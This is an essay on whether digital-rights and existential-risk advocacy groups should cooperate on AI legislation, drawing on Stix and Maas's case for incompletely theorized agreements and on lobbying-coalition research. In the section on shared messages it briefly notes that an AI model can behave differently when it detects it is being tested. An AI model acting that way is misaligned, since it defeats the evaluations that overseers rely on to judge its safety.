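Members of Congress and the groups that lobby them can support the same law for very different reasons. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, based their case for cooperation on this possibility. They proposed that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about more distant dangers make incompletely theorized agreements, in which the parties agree on a measure but not on the reasons for it.

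### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea in the 1990s to explain how judges decide cases together. Suppose a city bans a protest march. One judge may strike down the ban because she values open debate, and another because he distrusts officials who choose which marches to allow. They can reach the same ruling without settling what free speech is for. Stix and Maas add that such agreements made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

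"Bridging the Gap: The Case for an 'Incompletely Theorized Agreement' on AI Policy" sets two conditions for using such an agreement, in which parties support the same policy for different reasons. The underlying disagreement must look hard to resolve, at least in the time available, and the parties must share an urgent practical problem. Federal bills on frontier AI plausibly met both conditions in late 2026. Congress was going to vote again before anyone settled how likely AI is to escape human control.

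Stix and Maas suggested four subjects for agreements:

- norms for publishing AI research that people could misuse;
- international rules on military AI;
- policies against AI-generated disinformation; and
- limits on systems that let authorities secretly shape what people think and do.

A digital-rights group might object to the surveillance involved in the last of these. An existential-risk group might fear that one generation's rulers could use such systems to impose their values permanently. Both could support the same restriction. The Future of Life Institute had already worked with activists and lawyers on military AI for years. The list omits preemption and independent audits, the issues on which American groups later found the most agreement.

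Stix and Maas expected joint proposals to reduce public confusion and to last longer, because a rule that suits both groups cannot depend heavily on one forecast of AI's progress. They also thought officials would listen more to an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts, than to quarrelling interest groups. That benefit suits researchers better than advocates, because officials already know that EFF and the Future of Life Institute are interest groups and will still see them that way after a joint letter.

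Stix and Maas's historical evidence also comes from scientists. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between two leading nanotechnologists, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, reduced the field to a caricature, and Stix and Maas think it cost researchers a chance to influence policy. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar, California, and set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. In the 1950s and 1960s, experts who opposed missile defences agreed closely on what they wanted and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those defences.

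Three chosen cases cannot show that unity caused the successes. In the missile-defence case, the experts shared a theory of how nuclear deterrence worked as well as a policy goal, so the case is better evidence that agreement helps in general than that it helps without a common theory.

### The limits of such agreements

Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement that skips the underlying dispute may be brittle, because nobody has worked out its limits. For example, groups that unite against a ban on state AI laws may never have discussed what they would accept in exchange for such a ban, so one partner could trade away protections another needs.

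Policy agreements between digital-rights and existential-risk groups have been called a stopgap. If two groups settle on one policy quickly, they may end a discussion that would have led both to prefer another. For example, they might agree to ask for published safety frameworks when another month of discussion could have shown that both would rather have outside audits with a public summary.

The worst outcome, in their view, is a vague agreement, because it discourages open argument and delivers no policy in return. A statement such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" commits nobody to anything, unlike a certification scheme with named tests. The September 2026 letter to the Senate, posted by ARI (2026), is mostly specific, but its mention of chatbot rules for children is vague enough to cover the age checks that several digital-rights groups oppose.

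Stix and Maas concede that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent, which some would dispute. That assumption is much safer after the AI incidents of 2026 than it was in 2021.

### Two more ambitious arguments

Other arguments for cooperation ask the groups to agree on more. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the supposed gap between the two sets of concerns a mistake and wanted researchers to learn from each other. People focused on the long term should care about the short term because today's policies and collaborations could affect how things turn out much later, and their forecasting and contingency planning could be useful to people focused on the short term.

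This requires each side to believe that the other's work is worth reading. An incompletely theorized agreement, such as a joint letter, requires only that both sides want the same clause.

AlgorithmWatch, a digital-rights group in Germany and Switzerland, doubts that such an exchange can work. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that accountability work and long-term safety research could inform each other in theory. But they object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically endless number of future people, because the result outweighs any harm to people alive today and human rights become just another quantity to be outweighed. They write that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" as long as this method dominates.

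The objection is strong against longtermists who reason this way, but many people who fear extinction do not need to appeal to future generations to make their case. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive today is about 80 million expected deaths. AlgorithmWatch could answer that this number would still outweigh most present harms in any ranking, and that the 1% is a guess. Both points are fair, but they bear mainly on projects in which the groups have to set priorities together, and two organisations can ask for the same audit without doing that.

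Loi and colleagues also describe a route to catastrophe that existential-risk groups tend to neglect. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy might be unable to coordinate against an extreme danger. Stix and Maas similarly argued that present-day problems affect how vulnerable a society is to later ones. An existential-risk group that accepts this has its own reason to defend rights. AlgorithmWatch is open to borrowing forecasting and other quantitative methods, as long as the focus on numbers does not obscure concerns about justice and autonomy.

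A more political argument for cooperating emerged on the existential-risk side in 2023. On this view, a few companies are responsible for nearly all the dangers, and the remedy is to limit their power to make decisions that affect everyone, whether their systems are crude text generators or close to superintelligence. The two groups should therefore form a broad coalition to slow the companies' research, deflate hype and increase public scrutiny. Proponents cite solar geoengineering as a precedent, saying that fairly small coalitions held the technology back for at least a decade.

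This argument gives the groups a common opponent, and much of what they later said about preemption fits it well. But it requires them to agree on where the danger comes from, and some of them do not. EFF is at least as worried about government power as about corporate power, and a campaign against AI companies might strengthen the government. It is also unclear what the argument implies for open-weight models, which reduce companies' power but cannot be recalled.

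### Does a shared message cost accuracy?

Some people on the existential-risk side object that a large coalition makes its members less honest. A member group may hold back an unusual claim because its allies will find it strange, so the public doesn't hear everything the group believes. Over years, the group may also stop examining the claims it never makes.

Supporters of cooperation usually reply that allies bring knowledge as well as pressure. A security researcher may learn from a civil-rights lawyer that a proposed reporting rule would expose immigrants' data, and may teach the lawyer that a model can behave differently when it detects a test. This shared knowledge could justify losing some candour.

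However, the groups could exchange all this information without writing anything together, so the reply is a much stronger argument for contact than for a shared message. The case for a shared message has to rest on its political effect.

The loss of accuracy also depends on whether a text omits something or asserts something its signatories doubt. CDT Europe could defend leaving its criticism of loss of control out of the joint letter on Europe's AI code because that criticism was already public. A group that signs a claim it thinks is false can't defend itself that way.

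A carefully worded joint letter can hide disagreement among its signatories without saying anything false. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 70% could both accept the September letter's phrase "plausibly existential". A senator who reads the letter learns that 20 organisations take the danger seriously, but not how far apart their views are. The signatories could easily correct this by publishing their own estimates or reservations on the same day as the letter.

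### Do diverse coalitions win more often?

Stix and Maas assumed that a united community has much more influence than a divided one. Political scientists have tested related ideas on other subjects, and have two main explanations for why unlikely allies might do well. Allies can pool different resources, as advocates for the poor did before the 1996 US welfare reform, according to the book *Strange Bedfellows*. Their agreement is also a signal to legislators that a proposal has wide support, and the signal is hard to fake because such coalitions are difficult to hold together.

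Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. She measured success by whether a coalition got the policy it wanted. Coalitions that combined different economic and social interests succeeded significantly more often than uniform ones on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but less often on issues that attracted few. Junk's explanation is that politicians worry more about broad support when many people are watching, and that outside pressure gives coalition members more reason to overcome their differences.

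If the same pattern holds for AI in the United States, a diverse coalition should help in a well-publicised fight over preemption but could be a burden in a technical dispute over how to license auditors.

Congressional committees also seem to favour bills with diverse support. Among more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, committees were more likely to consider those backed by organisations from many industries and causes. Large but uniform coalitions had no such advantage, nor did coalitions that gave a lot of money to campaigns. The link between diverse support and committee consideration was stronger when different parties controlled parts of the government, as they will from January 2027. LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* therefore advises advocates to seek diverse partners for their top priorities. But committee consideration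 is an early step, and most bills that get that far still fail.

Agencies write the detailed rules after a law passes. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined comments that organisations co-signed on nearly 350 proposed federal rules. She told the Niskanen Center that she used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that appeared in both a coalition's comment and the final rule. Comments may quote the proposed rule, which would exaggerate the overlap, so she removed the quotations from about 225 comments and measured again. The scores with and without quotations had a correlation of about 0.92.

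Coalitions that mixed different kinds of organisation, such as Sony and the ACLU in Dwidar's example, had much more influence on agency rules, but mixing Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups gave no clear advantage. A coalition may therefore gain more from adding a union or a professional body than from adding a conservative group, at least once the work has moved to an agency.

Dwidar also found that coalitions had more influence on rules that attracted little attention. This finding is compatible with Junk's, because Dwidar compared coalitions' influence on little-noticed and prominent rules, while Junk asked when diversity helps. Little-noticed rules could be easier for every coalition to change even if diversity doesn't help there.

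The benefit of working together depends on the kind of coalition. In *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, also from 2021, Dwidar studied groups representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. When these groups lobbied for members who faced several disadvantages at once, the coalition's characteristics, including how diverse its organisations were, predicted influence, but simply being in a coalition did not.

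### How large is the advantage?

California provides the clearest effect sizes, because legislative staff record which organisations write to support or oppose each bill. Records of 33,176 bills from 1997 to 2018 make it possible to compare the size and diversity of a bill's support with whether it passed both chambers. Each extra supporter above the average, after subtracting opponents, went with a rise of about 1% to 3% in the odds of passage. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

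The diversity score is based on the share of supporters in each of 14 categories, such as business, labour and public-interest groups. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. If half the supporters are unions and half are businesses, the score is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.5. If all are unions, it is 0. A one-point rise in the score, the largest conceivable change, was associated with a rise of about 20% to 25% in the odds.

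These effects are modest. If a bill had a 20% chance of passing, a one-point rise in diversity would increase that chance to 23% or 24%, and twenty extra supporters would increase it to between 23% and 31%. Coalitions that were both very large and very diverse gained less from their size and from their diversity.

A bigger difficulty in applying these results is that the diversity score depends on how organisations are classified. Digital-rights and existential-risk groups are mostly nonprofits that campaign on public policy, so a researcher might well put them all in one category. Ten of each would then score 0, meaning no diversity, but would score 0.5 if the two types were classified separately.

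Legislators may put digital-rights and existential-risk groups in the same category, as a researcher would. A senator from Ohio could see a letter from EFF and the Future of Life Institute as a letter from two technology nonprofits. The studies therefore better support adding unions, parents' groups or churches to a coalition than bringing these two kinds of groups together.

### Why winners may attract allies

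All these studies compare coalitions that formed with those that did not, or diverse ones with uniform ones. Groups choose which campaigns to join, and they may prefer campaigns that already look likely to win. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a bipartisan coalition if they see bipartisanship as a sign that it will succeed.

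A hypothetical example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose 100 easy bills each have a 60% chance of passing, and 100 hard ones each have a 20% chance. Diverse coalitions don't change these chances, but they support 80 of the easy bills and only 20 of the hard ones. On average, 52 of the 100 bills with diverse coalitions will pass, compared with 28 of the 100 without. A researcher who could not tell easy bills from hard ones would wrongly conclude that diverse coalitions raise a bill's chance of passing by 24 percentage points.

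The opposite error is also possible. Campaigners may recruit more widely when a bill is in trouble, which would make diverse coalitions look weaker than they are. Statistical controls for the bill's subject and author help with both errors but cannot remove them, because lobbyists know things about a bill's prospects that aren't in any database.

An experiment can avoid this problem by choosing which coalition the legislator hears from. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) describes one in which congressional staff took part in simulated lobbying on health policy. It varied whether the interest-group coalition was credible, to test whether staff rely on credibility instead of the content of the coalition's arguments.

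Researchers could do the same for AI by showing staff one proposal for mandatory audits with different signatures. Some staff would see signatures only from existential-risk groups, some only from digital-rights groups, and some from both. If joint signatures made no difference to how seriously staff took the proposal, the political case for joint letters would be much weaker.

### When cooperation pays

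Suppose a group is deciding whether to campaign for a bill with a partner. The numbers are invented. The bill has a 20% chance of passing if the group campaigns separately and 30% if the two campaign together. If it passes, the group gains 100 points, so the joint campaign adds 10 points of expected value. The group loses 3 points by compromising on the message and spending time in meetings, whether or not the bill passes.

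The partner will also talk to legislators. If this adds a 10% chance that the final deal removes a protection worth 50 points to the group, the expected loss is 5 points. The second column shows the result for a 20% chance.

| | 10% added chance of losing the protection | 20% added chance of losing the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Better chance of passing the bill | +10 | +10 |
| Compromise | −3 | −3 |
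| Risk from the partner's bargaining | −5 | −10 |
| Net result | +2 | −3 |

The group breaks even when the added chance is 14%. Nobody can estimate a partner's behaviour that precisely, so in practice the group would be judging whether it trusts the partner.

The result is just as sensitive to how much the joint campaign helps. An increase from 20% to 30% is close to the most that 20 extra supporters might add if the California figures reflected cause and effect. If the chance rose only to 24%, the group would lose 4 points even with the more trustworthy partner.

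A group deciding whether to cooperate should count only the risk that cooperation adds. An existential-risk group could endorse a bill with broad preemption even if EFF had never signed a letter with it, so staying away would not protect EFF. Cooperation could even reduce the risk if the partners agreed in advance on what they would refuse. In the example, if such an agreement made losing the protection 5 percentage points less likely than if the partners worked separately, the group would gain 2.5 points from its partner's bargaining instead of losing 5. The whole campaign would then be worth 9.5 points.

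A joint campaign can also benefit one partner and leave the other worse off. An existential-risk group that highly values a shutdown power, for example, might worry that its digital-rights ally would give up that power to win a privacy clause.

### Forms of cooperation

Groups can adjust these risks by choosing how closely to work together.

| Form | What it requires | Main risk it controls |
|---|---|---|
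| Sharing information | Personal contact and rules on confidentiality | Mistakes about a bill or about each other's positions |
| A letter on one clause | Agreement on a short text | Appearing to endorse a partner's wider views |
| An agreed list of refusals | Promises about which deals to reject | A partner trading away something another needs |
| Shared electoral demands | Money or members, and suitable legal structures | Politicians ignoring or forgetting requests |
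| A standing alliance | Staff, regular meetings and a way to make decisions | Partners abandoning each other after a single campaign |

Sharing information is the form of cooperation easiest to reconcile with independence, because nobody has to change a public position. For example, AlgorithmWatch examined chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland and found that the safeguards did not properly recognise and protect regional candidates. An organisation that tests frontier models could use that result to look for other safeguards that work only for famous people. In return, it could explain to AlgorithmWatch what its own tests can and cannot detect.

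A letter on one clause comes closest to what Stix and Maas had in mind. The June 2026 letter that Demand Progress organised asked congressional leaders to reject one bill, the Great American AI Act. Groups concerned about deepfakes, workers or the military could sign it without adopting each other's programmes. But such a letter doesn't commit signatories to anything afterwards, so a group could oppose one preemption bill in June and support a slightly different one in July.

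A list of refusals is meant to address that problem. The September letter to the Senate came close to one, since it opposed trading strong state laws for weaker federal standards and described its requests as a minimum. More than 50 groups went further two days after the November election. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that they asked Democratic leaders to give the relevant committees only to members who would support binding safeguards, refuse to override stronger state laws, and take no money from the AI industry's political committees. Demand Progress, ARI, Encode and The Tech Oversight Project led the effort.

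Both letters made demands of politicians and placed no obligation on the groups, but they still make a later betrayal more damaging to the group that commits it. If Encode endorsed a bill with sweeping preemption, its partners could quote the November letter back at it. In a firmer arrangement, the groups would promise each other to reject certain deals, or at least to give a few days' warning before endorsing a bill.

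If every member adds a provision that the coalition must refuse, the coalition may be unable to support any bill that could pass. A short list of such promises is easier to keep and gives negotiators more room.

Shared electoral demands put more pressure on politicians. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that an organisation called Guardrails Action warned candidates in October that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation. On the same day, a political committee called Guardrails Alliance began targeting Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026).

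Many advocacy groups would need a separate political arm to campaign for or against candidates, because US law bars tax-exempt charities from doing so. Elections also strain broad coalitions more than lawmaking does. The Monkey Cage's *Interest Groups and Strange Bedfellows* (2009) describes research by Matt Grossmann and Casey Dominguez, who found that interest groups' ties resembled two rival party coalitions in elections but not in debates over legislation. A conservative group and a progressive one may be able to support the same audit requirement even if they could never support the same candidate.

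A standing alliance requires the most from its members but can change what they care about. *Power in a Union* examines partnerships between labour unions and LGBT groups, which had few earlier ties. The partnerships encouraged unions to include sexual orientation in the non-discrimination clauses of their contracts, and encouraged parties close to labour to take up LGBT interests. In AI policy, a comparable change would be an existential-risk group lobbying against police facial recognition, or EFF drafting a shutdown law with court review.

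California's records also suggest that having worked together before matters. Groups representing racial minorities generally gained less than others from coalitions that were both large and diverse. That disadvantage largely disappeared in the quarter of coalitions whose members had most often taken the same side before. Established partners may negotiate better, or legislators may take them more seriously. But groups that get along well are also more likely to keep working together, which could also explain the pattern.

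An alliance is the form of cooperation that best prevents one-off betrayals, because a partner that breaks a promise today will need help again next year. It also puts the most pressure on members to shield each other from criticism, which is the main worry of groups that value their independence. Members could limit that pressure by keeping the right to publish dissenting views and agreeing at the start how anyone can leave.
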